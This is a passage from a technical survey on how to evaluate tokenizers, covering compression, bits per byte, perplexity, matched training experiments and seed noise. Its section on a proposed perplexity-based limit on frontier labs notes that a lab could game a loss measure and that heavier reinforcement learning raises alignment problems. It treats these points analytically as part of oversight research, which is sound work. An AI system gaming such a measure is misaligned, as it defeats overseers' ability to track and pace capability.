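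An order of 2.5 best fitted Zouhar and colleagues' translation results. This supports the concern about common tokens but not the concern about rare tokens, even though they call the rare-token concern the most intuitive explanation. Dagan and colleagues also found little sign that rare tokens do harm. Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries makes the average token rarer, but their models' HumanEval scores stayed between 20.5 and 20.8 percent.

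Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that a model can predict text better while using its vocabulary less evenly. They enlarged a vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries while keeping the data and compute the same. Every common word was already a single token at 24,000, so the new entries only made token frequencies more uneven. Loss on rare words rose, as expected from the channel argument, but total loss fell, almost entirely because the model predicted the 2,500 most common words better. These words also make up about 75 percent of the tokens in common benchmarks, so the benefit carried over to those benchmarks.

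The strings of 0s and 1s are another counterexample. Single characters have the maximum Shannon efficiency of 1, but the transformers failed to learn from them. The four-character blocks are easier to predict, even though their efficiency is only 0.86.

Evenness metrics also leave out context, which language models depend on. Erdogan and colleagues trained BPE tokenizers on increasing amounts of English text. The entropy of single tokens rose from about 7 to 10.5 bits, while the uncertainty about a token given the three or four before it fell from about 1 bit to nearly zero. That drop probably overstates how predictable the text became, because they estimated it from the test text itself, where a sequence that occurs only once looks perfectly predictable.

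### Two extreme tokenizers

A vocabulary of whole words has an ideal fertility of 1, but the model has to learn "compress", "compressed" and "compressing" from separate examples, and it has no token for a new word. Whittington and colleagues point out that if the vocabulary has room for every string in a dataset, the best compression comes from making each string a single token. If the dataset were a million different, equally likely documents, each would take log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits. Each sequence would be one token long and all tokens would be equally common, but a model could learn nothing about language from them.

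This tokenizer would fail on a new document, so measuring compression on new text would reveal the problem. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that there are less obvious cases in which a tokenizer compresses its training data well but not new data.

Arithmetic coding is a harder test because it also compresses new text well. It uses a language model's probabilities to turn a text into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives "t" a probability of 0.5 as the first letter, and the coder assigns it the interval from 0 to 0.5. If the next letter is "h" with probability 0.75 or "o" with probability 0.25, then "th" gets the interval from 0 to 0.375 and "to" gets the interval from 0.375 to 0.5. Every binary fraction that starts with 0.011 lies in the second interval, so the code for "to" is 011, which has three bits because the probability of "to" is 1/8.

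Lester and colleagues compressed web text this way with a 3-million-parameter model, cut the bits into tokens and trained larger models on them. The table compares the result with an ordinary UnigramLM tokenizer. The last three columns are in bits per byte.

| Encoding | Bytes per token | Equal probabilities | Token frequencies only | Trained model with 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
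| UnigramLM | 4.28 | 3.50 | 2.44 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic coding, 8-bit tokens | 5.49 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Arithmetic coding restarted every 16 bits, 16-bit tokens | 5.3 | 3.01 | 2.98 | 0.94 |

Plain arithmetic coding should help a model most if compression helps, because it produces the shortest sequences and uses tokens almost perfectly evenly. But models trained on its output, at every size tested from 25 million to 2 billion parameters, learned only to give all tokens equal probability.

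The main problem is that a word's code depends on all the text before it, so the same token stands for different text each time. Lester and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to undo the coding by having it predict the original text from the compressed tokens. It got 76.98 percent of the bytes right, compared with 76.86 percent for a model that never saw the compressed tokens. When they restarted the coder every 16 bits, accuracy rose to 95.3 percent. Language models could then learn from the tokens too, though they still predicted text worse than models with the UnigramLM tokenizer.

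Restarting less often improved compression but made the tokens harder to learn from. Restarting every 128 bits still gave the second-best bits per byte at most model sizes, behind restarting every 16 bits, even though the 128-bit models learned almost nothing. Nearly all of their performance came from the head start that Goldman and colleagues describe. That head start helps, but a model that learns well can more than make up for a worse one. Ordinary tokenizers avoid the decoding problem because each token always stands for the same text, so a developer can't use this experiment to decide which of two BPE tokenizers is better.

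### Compression as a measure of cost

Compression is useful for estimating costs even if it doesn't predict quality. Lester and colleagues approximate the arithmetic operations a model needs per token as twice its number of parameters, which gives

operations per byte = 2 × parameters ÷ bytes per token

A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 billion operations per byte if its tokens average four bytes, and 2.8 billion if they average five. A developer can calculate this 20 percent reduction without training anything. A model also generates its tokens one after another, so fewer tokens can mean a shorter wait for the user. Companies often charge per token, so compression also affects how fairly a model treats speakers of different languages, as Whittington and colleagues note.

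A larger vocabulary can reduce the number of tokens, but it also needs more memory. Dagan and colleagues count two vectors per vocabulary entry, one for reading the token and one for predicting it. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, going from 32,000 to 128,000 entries adds 2 × 4,096 × 96,000 ≈ 786 million parameters. Fewer tokens save memory because a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. With 32 layers and no special memory-saving design, that is 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token. The larger vocabulary therefore saves memory overall only if it removes more than 3,000 tokens in total from the texts the model is processing at once. That is realistic for long documents or many simultaneous users, but not for one short question.

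Using fewer tokens is also only one way to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared a 3.3-billion-parameter model at 4 bytes per token with a 6.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bytes per token. Both needed about the same compute per byte of text to run, but the smaller model scored 70.6 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and the larger scored 68.6 percent. They still advise compressing more than is optimal for training when the compute needed to run the model matters. Developers already make a similar trade when they train a small model on more text than is optimal because it will take less compute to use.

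## Choosing the result to predict: text prediction or task scores

Before testing a metric, a developer has to decide whether it should forecast how well the finished model predicts text or how well it performs tasks. Text prediction gives a precise score, but most users care about tasks, and a tokenizer that improves one may not improve the other.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity is the traditional measure of text prediction. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. For example, a model with an average loss of 4 bits per token has a perplexity of 2⁴ = 16, the same as if every prediction were a guess among 16 equally likely tokens.

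Perplexity can't compare models with different tokenizers because it is an average per token. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Bits per token | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 16 | 4 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| B | 200 | 32 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

B has twice the perplexity of A, but both models give the whole text the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. B's tokens are harder to predict only because each covers more text. Dividing the total bits by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference:

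bits per byte = tokens × log₂(perplexity) ÷ bytes = log₂(perplexity) ÷ bytes per token

Perplexity is a biased test of whether compression helps. Tokenizers that compress more tend to give higher perplexity, and so look worse, even if all the models predict the text equally well.

Taylor and McCoy measured the size of this effect for 18 open models using WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recalculated each model's perplexity using its total loss divided by the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer produces. Mixtral 8x7B's tokenizer produced 13.8 percent more tokens than Llama 3's, so its perplexity rose from 4.10 to 4.99. The perplexity of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose only from 4.74 to 4.90, which changed Mixtral's result from better than Gemma's to slightly worse. Mixtral needed about 670,000 bits in total for the text, and Gemma needed about 662,000.

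The correction reverses the order of only four of the 153 pairs of models, and the models in each of those four pairs were adjacent in the original ranking. So raw perplexity can still separate a very good model from a poor one, but it fails on close comparisons, the kind a developer faces when only the tokenizer differs.

Bits per byte has a smaller flaw. Several token sequences can represent the same text, and a model gives each some probability, but the usual calculation counts only the sequence the tokenizer produces. Suppose a model gives that sequence a probability of 0.010 and all the alternatives together 0.001. The usual calculation gives 6.64 bits, while the full probability of 0.011 gives 6.51. Taylor and McCoy mention a method that adds up the alternatives, but it takes much more computation.

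### Testing the objective and the search separately

Yavuz and colleagues used bits per byte to study why models with BPE often predict text better than models with UnigramLM. Many readers have taken such results as evidence that compression is a good aim for a tokenizer. The researchers added two algorithms to cover all four combinations of aim and search method, so that they could separate the effects of the two.

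| Search | Aim: fewest tokens | Aim: most probable text |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up: merge characters into longer tokens | BPE | BottomUpLL |
| Top-down: prune a large vocabulary | TopDownComp | UnigramLM |

"Most probable" again means most probable under the simple model that uses only token frequencies. At each step, BottomUpLL makes the merge that most reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text with this model. It therefore favors pairs that occur together more often than expected by chance.

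Suppose a 1,000-token text contains the letter "q" 20 times, always directly before a "u", and "u" 40 times in total. The letters "t" and "e" occur 100 times each, and "t" comes directly before "e" 30 times. BPE would merge "t" and "e", because that removes 30 tokens instead of 20. BottomUpLL would merge "q" and "u", because that saves about 101 bits, while merging "t" and "e" saves only about 18.

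The researchers used educational web pages to build English tokenizers with vocabularies of about 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 entries, all with the same pre-tokenization rules. They then trained models with 100 million, 300 million and 500 million parameters for every tokenizer, and models with 1 billion parameters for the largest vocabulary. In a multilingual experiment, they trained billion-parameter models on a mixture of English, German, Spanish, Turkish and Chinese.

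Bottom-up search almost always gave better text prediction than top-down search. With the same aim, vocabulary and model size, it had lower bits per byte in 19 of 20 English comparisons and all ten multilingual ones. In the one exception, TopDownComp was lower than BPE by 0.0003.

The choice of aim had a less consistent effect. With bottom-up search, aiming for probable text gave the better English model in seven of ten cases, but with top-down search, aiming for few tokens was better in nine of ten and tied in the tenth. The table shows the English models with 500 million parameters, and its token counts all come from the same set of test documents.

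| Tokenizer | Tokens, 8,000 entries (millions) | Bits per byte | Tokens, 128,000 entries (millions) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 59.6 | 0.8435 | 46.9 | 0.8210 |
| TopDownComp | 59.3 | 0.8441 | 50.3 | 0.8226 |
| BottomUpLL | 61.2 | 0.8420 | 47.1 | 0.8207 |
| UnigramLM | 68.4 | 0.8472 | 55.5 | 0.8283 |

With the small vocabulary, TopDownComp compresses best but comes third in bits per byte. BottomUpLL predicts text best, although it produces 3 percent more tokens than TopDownComp. It also predicts text best at the two smaller model sizes. The Spearman correlation between token count and bits per byte in this table is 0.2 for the small vocabulary and 0.8 for the large one.

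The results at large vocabularies are therefore not a strong counterexample to compression as a metric. At those sizes, the bottom-up tokenizers produce fewer tokens than the top-down ones and make the text more probable under the simple model. UnigramLM does worse than BPE even on the quantity it was designed to optimize, needing 555 million bits where BPE needs 522 million. One likely reason is that bottom-up search can calculate the gain from a merge exactly, while top-down search can only estimate the loss from removing a token, because the removal can change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text. Developers should therefore judge a tokenizer by measuring what it does, not by what its algorithm aims to optimize.

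Some of the advantage of bottom-up search may come from extra training text. The English models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which at the largest vocabulary gave the BPE models about 19 percent more text than the UnigramLM models. But at the smallest vocabulary, BottomUpLL models beat BPE models despite training on slightly less text. The gap between search methods was also larger in the multilingual experiment, where every model trained on the full mixture, so extra text probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

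### The ranking on a grammar test

Yavuz and colleagues also tested the models on BLiMP, a set of paired sentences. The two sentences in a pair differ by as little as one word, and only one is grammatical. A pair might be "The keys to the cabinet are lost" and "The keys to the cabinet is lost". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

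The models ranked differently by bits per byte than by BLiMP score. Among the English billion-parameter models, the one with UnigramLM was the worst at predicting text (0.787 bits per byte) but had the best BLiMP score, 81.8 percent. The BPE model was the best at predicting text (0.779) and scored 80.5 percent. Top-down search had the higher BLiMP score in 12 of the 20 English comparisons between search methods, bottom-up search had the higher score in 6, and the other 2 were ties.

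BLiMP scores are too noisy to show that top-down search is better for grammar. When the researchers retrained the 100-million-parameter models with three random seeds, the standard deviation of each tokenizer's BLiMP score was between 0.4 and 2 percentage points, so the 1.3-point gap between UnigramLM and BPE, from one run each, could easily be luck. For the same models, the standard deviation of bits per byte was below 0.001, while the best and worst tokenizers with the largest vocabulary were 0.016 apart.

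That precision is the main practical argument for bits per byte. A document of a few thousand tokens gives a few thousand measurements, each on a continuous scale, while a sentence pair gives one right or wrong answer. The two scores also measure different things. Choosing "are" over "is" is a tiny part of predicting a web page, so a tokenizer could help with most words and still make subject-verb agreement slightly harder to learn.

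The multilingual models' scores come from similar tests in other languages. The grammar columns are in percent. Bits per byte are comparable only within a column, because the texts and the number of bytes per character differ between languages.

| Tokenizer | German bits per byte | German grammar | Turkish bits per byte | Turkish grammar | Chinese bits per byte | Chinese grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
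| BPE | 0.943 | 95.5 | 0.894 | 89.0 | 1.246 | 79.9 |
| TopDownComp | 0.971 | 96.6 | 0.926 | 85.3 | 1.343 | 71.8 |
| BottomUpLL | 0.942 | 95.2 | 0.893 | 87.3 | 1.244 | 80.3 |
| UnigramLM | 0.968 | 96.4 | 0.925 | 89.7 | 1.358 | 72.8 |

The two measures agree in Chinese, where bottom-up search lowers bits per byte by 7 to 8 percent and raises the grammar score by about 8 points. In German, it also clearly improves text prediction, but it lowers grammar scores by about 1 point. The Turkish models show no pattern by search method, since the best grammar score (UnigramLM) and the worst (TopDownComp) both come from top-down methods. Yavuz and colleagues suggest that top-down search may help with languages whose words have many forms, but TopDownComp's Turkish result is evidence against a general rule.

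A metric that predicts bits per byte may therefore fail to predict task scores. Validating the metric against text prediction doesn't show whether better text prediction makes a model more useful.

### From a model's loss to its abilities

Loss is an average over a whole text, so a large change in one ability can have little effect on it. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens in a text are answers to arithmetic problems, and a model needs 5 bits for each. If it learns arithmetic and then needs 1 bit for each, its average loss falls by only 0.04 bits per token. Another model could achieve about the same reduction by predicting the other 99 percent of tokens 0.04 bits better, without learning any arithmetic.

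Loss and abilities are still closely correlated across models that differ greatly in quality. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open-weight models, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that can reason at length before answering. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, which is the model after pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. He corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers and used only text published after all the models' training data ended. He measured abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

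A linear regression on the base model's loss and the finished model's release date explained 90 percent of the variation in the index. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 percent of their progress would have occurred with no improvement in loss.

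The choice of text made little difference to this estimate. Ivanov tried web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and losses on the three were strongly correlated. But the confidence interval for the 52 percent estimate is 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

The gains at equal loss probably come mostly from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, write code and solve problems. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behavior more likely. The base model's loss is fixed before these stages begin, so it can't reflect what they add.

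### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about this in late 2026, when OpenAI proposed using perplexity to limit how fast the leading laboratories advance. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a model to compress, or equivalently predict, a huge body of text, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. On this view, the underlying progress is in text prediction, and a common measure of it would let laboratories agree on limits. Each would stop at a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

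On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI supported the proposal by measuring the log-perplexity (average loss) of 13 of its models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further major abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68.

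Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that it misses much of what makes finished models capable. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists figures from the reply for four OpenAI models, with abilities measured on an index that Anthropic uses internally:

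| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third on the index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 on the index with hardly any change in loss.

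Kaplan also objected to basing a limit on loss. A laboratory that reached the limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The laboratory could also game the measure. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable in other ways.

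Despite these objections, the measure could still be useful for slowing progress. If Ivanov's estimate held for closed models, a cap on loss could cut the rate of improvement by about half. Pachocki also proposed using loss alongside other measurements. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure highly useful for following models from a single developer, even though it leaves out "at least half the picture".

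Loss has also improved faster without a matching change in measured ability. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR. Two indexes of model abilities show no such change in trend. On December 5, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, for instance to work through a problem in steps, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

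The tokenizer may have distorted OpenAI's curve too. thezvi reports a concern that the scores don't account for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the scores are averages per token and the new tokens are longer, later models would look worse than they are. For example, if the new tokenizer produced 5 percent fewer tokens from the test code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Using bits per byte would avoid this problem when comparing one company's models, but it would not make OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores comparable, because each company tests on its own data. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

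The gaming objection hardly matters to a developer choosing a tokenizer, who has no reason to fool a private test. The objection about post-training matters less here than for a limit on whole laboratories, because matched base models have had no post-training. Bits per byte is therefore a reasonable first target for a tokenizer metric. But it can't show whether a tokenizer will make later reinforcement learning more or less effective, and a small improvement may not help with the tasks the developer cares about, so those tasks need separate tests.

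### Tasks on which models only guess

A task can test a metric only if the models being compared score differently on it. Small models often score about the same because many tests are too hard for them. For example, Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, where random guessing gives 25 percent.

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

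score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

By this formula, GPT-2 could answer about 10 percent of the questions without guessing. If k is close to zero for every model in a study, their scores differ only by chance, so even a perfect proxy for model quality would have an expected correlation of zero with the scores.

The problem remains when models do slightly better than chance. On a test with 1,000 four-option questions, luck alone gives a guessing model's score a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The correlation we can expect to observe is roughly

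observed correlation = true correlation × √(variance from skill ÷ (variance from skill + variance from luck))

Suppose a metric predicts skill perfectly, so the true correlation is 1. The observed correlation will be only about 0.34 if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and about 0.96 if the standard deviation is 5 points. A weak correlation on a very hard test is therefore not good evidence against a metric.

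When models guess on a task, a useless metric can also appear to predict their scores. With five tokenizers and random scores, a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction occurs one time in twelve. If a developer tries ten unrelated metrics on the same scores, the chance that at least one reaches this level is about 58 percent.

Scores near the maximum cause the same difficulty. About 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent by answering correctly. GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent, which leaves little room for differences between strong models.

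Yavuz and colleagues' English models scored between 69 and 82 percent on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50 percent. The mismatch between BLiMP scores and bits per byte must therefore have a cause other than near-chance performance, such as variation between training runs or a real difference between learning grammar and predicting text.

On harder tests, developers can record the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. If a better tokenizer raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.20 while a wrong option stays at 0.50, the answer is still wrong, but the recorded score improves. Developers who count right answers should use tasks on which a trial model of the same size scores clearly above chance and below the maximum. They should choose these tasks before computing any correlations, since dropping tasks afterwards could remove the ones on which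 the metric fails.

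## Training comparison models that differ only in the tokenizer

Once developers have chosen the result that a metric should predict, they need models to test the metric on. These models should have the same design and training and differ only in the tokenizer. Published models are a poor choice because they differ in other ways too, as Qwen 3 and Llama 3 do in architecture, training data and training time. Even models trained for the test can't be matched perfectly, because changing the tokenizer also changes a model's size, the amount of text it is trained on and sometimes the text that counts toward its score. Developers have to decide which of these to hold fixed, and the decision affects what the test measures.

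### Fourteen models with a shared starting point

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models for *TokSuite*, each with a different existing tokenizer. The tokenizers include those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and their vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5, which treats every byte as a token, to about 256,000. All the models trained for 100,000 steps on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text.

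The researchers also matched the models' starting points, because a lucky set of random initial values can help a model. They merged the 14 vocabularies into one "super vocabulary" and gave each entry a single starting vector, so if two tokenizers both have the token "the", their models start with the same vector for it.

To compare the models, the researchers wrote 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", and native speakers translated them into the other four languages. The speakers then altered the questions as real users might, with typos, missing accents, the wrong keyboard or decorative letters. Smaller sets of questions covered arithmetic and science. The researchers measured each model's drop in accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original questions, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent is a drop of 0.25.

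TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, 0.17, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes from English text. The other 13 tokenizers had average drops between 0.22 and 0.27. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster benefits from consistency, because it treats "hello" the same way with or without a space in front, while many tokenizers have a separate token for each. Compression did not explain the differences, since ByT5's tokenizer, which produces the most tokens per word, tied for the second-smallest drop.

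TokenMonster's lead may be partly an artifact of the measure. The model trained with TokenMonster answered 88 percent of the original English questions correctly, compared with 98 percent for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, and a model that starts closer to chance has less accuracy to lose.

TokSuite shows that tokenizers matter but can't show which property is responsible, because its 14 tokenizers differ in algorithm, vocabulary size, pre-tokenization and source text all at once. Meister instead built 44 tokenizers from the same collection of texts and varied the algorithm, the pre-tokenization rules and the mixture of languages and code. Even then, an apparent effect of one property can be due to another. The share of programmer-chosen names that a tokenizer splits correlated at 0.53 with bits per byte, but the correlation fell to −0.03 among the plain BPE tokenizers.

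### Vocabulary size

The TokSuite models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters solely because their vocabularies differ in size. Larger vocabularies also tend to compress better, so compression could seem to predict performance when the real cause is model size. Lopardo and colleagues checked for this by correlating vocabulary size with score. The correlation was 0.48 for the average score over the five languages, which was not significant with 14 models, and a significant 0.81 for Italian.

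The problem is worse for small models. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, trained models of two sizes with each of six tokenizers. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the smaller model's parameter count from 337 to 566 million (68 percent) and the larger model's from 2.6 to 3.2 billion (23 percent).

Shrinking the rest of the network to keep the total parameter count constant would not make the comparison fair either, because the model with the larger vocabulary would then do less computation per token. A model uses its other parameters on every token, but only looks up one vector per token in the input table.

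Meister avoided the problem by giving every tokenizer about 128,000 entries. In these models, three tables that grow with the vocabulary hold 591 million of the 1.27 billion parameters, so even a moderate difference in vocabulary size would have noticeably changed the parameter count. But because the vocabulary size was fixed, the results can't show whether a metric helps choose it.

### Training budget

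Suppose tokenizers A and B have equally large vocabularies, but A averages 4.0 bytes per token and B averages 4.5. We can give their models the same number of tokens or the same text:

| Budget | Tokens for A | Text for A | Tokens for B | Text for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 10 billion | 40 GB | 10 billion | 45 GB |
| Equal text | 10 billion | 40 GB | 8.9 billion | 40 GB |

When both models are trained on the same number of tokens, they use about the same compute, but B's model is trained on 12.5 percent more text. This comparison tests which tokenizer gives the better model for a fixed amount of compute when text is plentiful. Any benefit from the extra text counts in favor of compression, which is reasonable because a developer would get that benefit too.

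When both models train on the same text, B's model uses 11 percent less compute. This comparison tests which tokenizer makes better use of limited text, as for a language with little written material online. Results are most informative when the better model had fewer resources. This happens if B's model performs better with equal text, since it used less compute, or if A's model performs better with equal tokens, since it trained on less text.

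These handicaps can be large. Altıntaş and colleagues used the same number of training tokens for every model, so the one with ByT5's tokenizer was trained on about 100 GB of text, the one with Comma's on 278 GB, and the one with Gemma 2's on 471 GB. They chose this over equal amounts of text because the length of training strongly affects performance, and equal text would have given some models too little training or too much.

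They also retrained four models on equal text to check whether the choice mattered. That text came to 170 billion tokens with Comma's tokenizer and 100 billion with Gemma 2's. The average drops on altered questions changed by at most 0.03, but on the original questions Comma's accuracy rose from 84 to 86 percent and Gemma 2's fell from 86 to 81 percent, reversing their order. Chance probably explains Gemma 2's fall better than the change in budget does, because there were only 40 questions per language and its training was only about 5 percent shorter than before.

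Lotz and colleagues trained all their models on the same text. Lopardo and colleagues used the same text within each language for the models they trained themselves, and gave more bytes to languages that need more bytes for the same content. Meister trained all models on the same number of tokens, then trained five of them for another 10 billion tokens, which roughly doubled their budget. The ranking of these five by bits per byte stayed the same. This is some evidence that the exact budget isn't critical, though five models are too few to settle it.

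### The text that counts toward the score

Even when models are trained the same way, their scores aren't comparable if they cover different text. Meister's three defective English-only tokenizers made their models look much better at predicting code because the models never had to predict the bytes that the tokenizers deleted.

One of the three, which used GPT-4o's pre-tokenization rules, scored 0.371 bits per byte on code, the second-best result among 25 tokenizers. After Meister repaired the tokenizer, a newly trained model scored 0.399 and ranked 23rd. One of the deleted bytes was the carriage return, an old line-ending character. It occurred in about 3 percent of the test documents and in none of the 10,001 training documents that Meister sampled, so the models that had to predict it had probably never been trained on it.

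### Near-duplicate tokenizers

A correlation is more convincing when it comes from more tokenizers, but only if they are really different. Suppose a metric and model quality have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 across five tokenizers. Chance alone produces a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 23 percent of the time. Now suppose we add three trivial variants of each tokenizer, each with the same metric value and model quality as the original. The variants add no evidence and the correlation is still 0.7, but a standard test treats the 20 tokenizers as independent and puts the probability of such a chance result below 0.1 percent.

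Meister reduced this problem by grouping 39 tokenizers into 31 families. Members of a family share an algorithm, pre-tokenization rules and training mixture, and differ only in a minor setting. The main correlations use 29 tokenizers, each from a different family. When testing whether metrics could predict the quality of a new tokenizer's model, Meister excluded that tokenizer's whole family from the fitting so that the prediction couldn't rely on results from a near-copy.

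Tokenizers from families that differ in design can still be nearly identical. Two UnigramLM tokenizers count as separate families because one groups digits from the right and the other from the left. Neither learned any token with more than one digit, so the grouping made no difference, and the two vocabularies share all but 11 of their 128,256 entries. The models trained with them have the same bits per byte to four decimal places. The 29 tokenizers therefore provide somewhat less evidence than 29 independent ones would.

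### Seed noise

Meister measured seed noise, the variation in a score between runs with different random seeds, by retraining the models for five tokenizers three or four times each. The standard deviation was 0.00109 bits per byte. On MBPP, a test of short Python programming problems, it was 6.4 percentage points.

When we compare two models trained once each, both scores contain noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large. A difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level if it exceeds about

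1.96 × √2 × seed standard deviation

This is 0.0030 bits per byte, or 18 percentage points on MBPP. The table compares a BPE tokenizer that uses GPT-4o's pre-tokenization rules with four others built from the same mixture of text. The MBPP scores come from a second set of models that Meister trained only on mathematics and code.

| Other tokenizer | Difference in bits per byte | Large enough? | Difference on MBPP (points) | Large enough? |
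|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, digits grouped from the right | 0.0007 | No | 10.2 | No |
| BPE, rules modeled on Claude's | 0.0025 | No | 7.6 | No |
| BPE, punctuation always separate | 0.0054 | Yes | 5.6 | No |
| UnigramLM, GPT-4o's rules | 0.0207 | Yes | 17.4 | Just short |

The last MBPP difference may still be real. The UnigramLM model and the model trained with a near-duplicate of its tokenizer both solved no problems, so the noise is probably smaller for scores near zero.

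The 20 best tokenizers differ by at most 0.0069 bits per byte. If they were all equally good, seed noise alone would typically spread their scores over about 0.004. Some of the differences are therefore real, but the exact ranking means little. The best score, 0.7116, belongs to a tokenizer that Meister included as a control. It matches the BPE tokenizer in the table on every reported metric and differs only in a technical limit on its training files. The BPE tokenizer's model scored 0.7131, so the control ranked first by luck.

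More training runs reduce the noise. A developer would need about ten runs per tokenizer to detect a difference of 0.001 bits per byte. Retraining would help much more than adding MBPP problems. The test has 500 problems, and if the answers were independent, the score of a model that solves 17 percent of them would have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. The actual standard deviation is almost four times that, so retraining must change many answers together.

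Seed noise limits the correlation that any metric can achieve. MBPP scores have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points across Meister's tokenizers, and seed noise, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, accounts for more than half of the variance. Even a perfect metric would have an expected correlation of only about 0.68 with scores from single runs. For bits per byte, the limit is about 0.99.

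The same caution applies to TokSuite. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version with three seeds, and its average drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.27. That spread is more than half the range across the 13 tokenizers ranked below TokenMonster. Most of the differences they report are statistically significant, but their tests account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, not from retraining the models.

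### Small models as a cheaper test

Training small models is a compromise between computing a metric and training full-size models. Lotz and colleagues tested whether results from models with about 350 million parameters could predict which tokenizers would do best at 2.7 billion. Most of the small models took around 85 percent fewer GPU hours to train than their larger counterparts. All six small models took about 1,560 GPU hours in total, less than the 1,650 needed for a single large model with GPT-2's tokenizer.

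They trained models of both sizes on English web text and tested them on English multiple-choice questions. They then trained the models further on two tasks, summarizing English news articles and translating between English and Czech, German, Russian or Chinese. In the table, lower translation errors and higher summary scores are better.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Translation error, 350M | Translation error, 2.7B | Summary score, 350M | Summary score, 2.7B |
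|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
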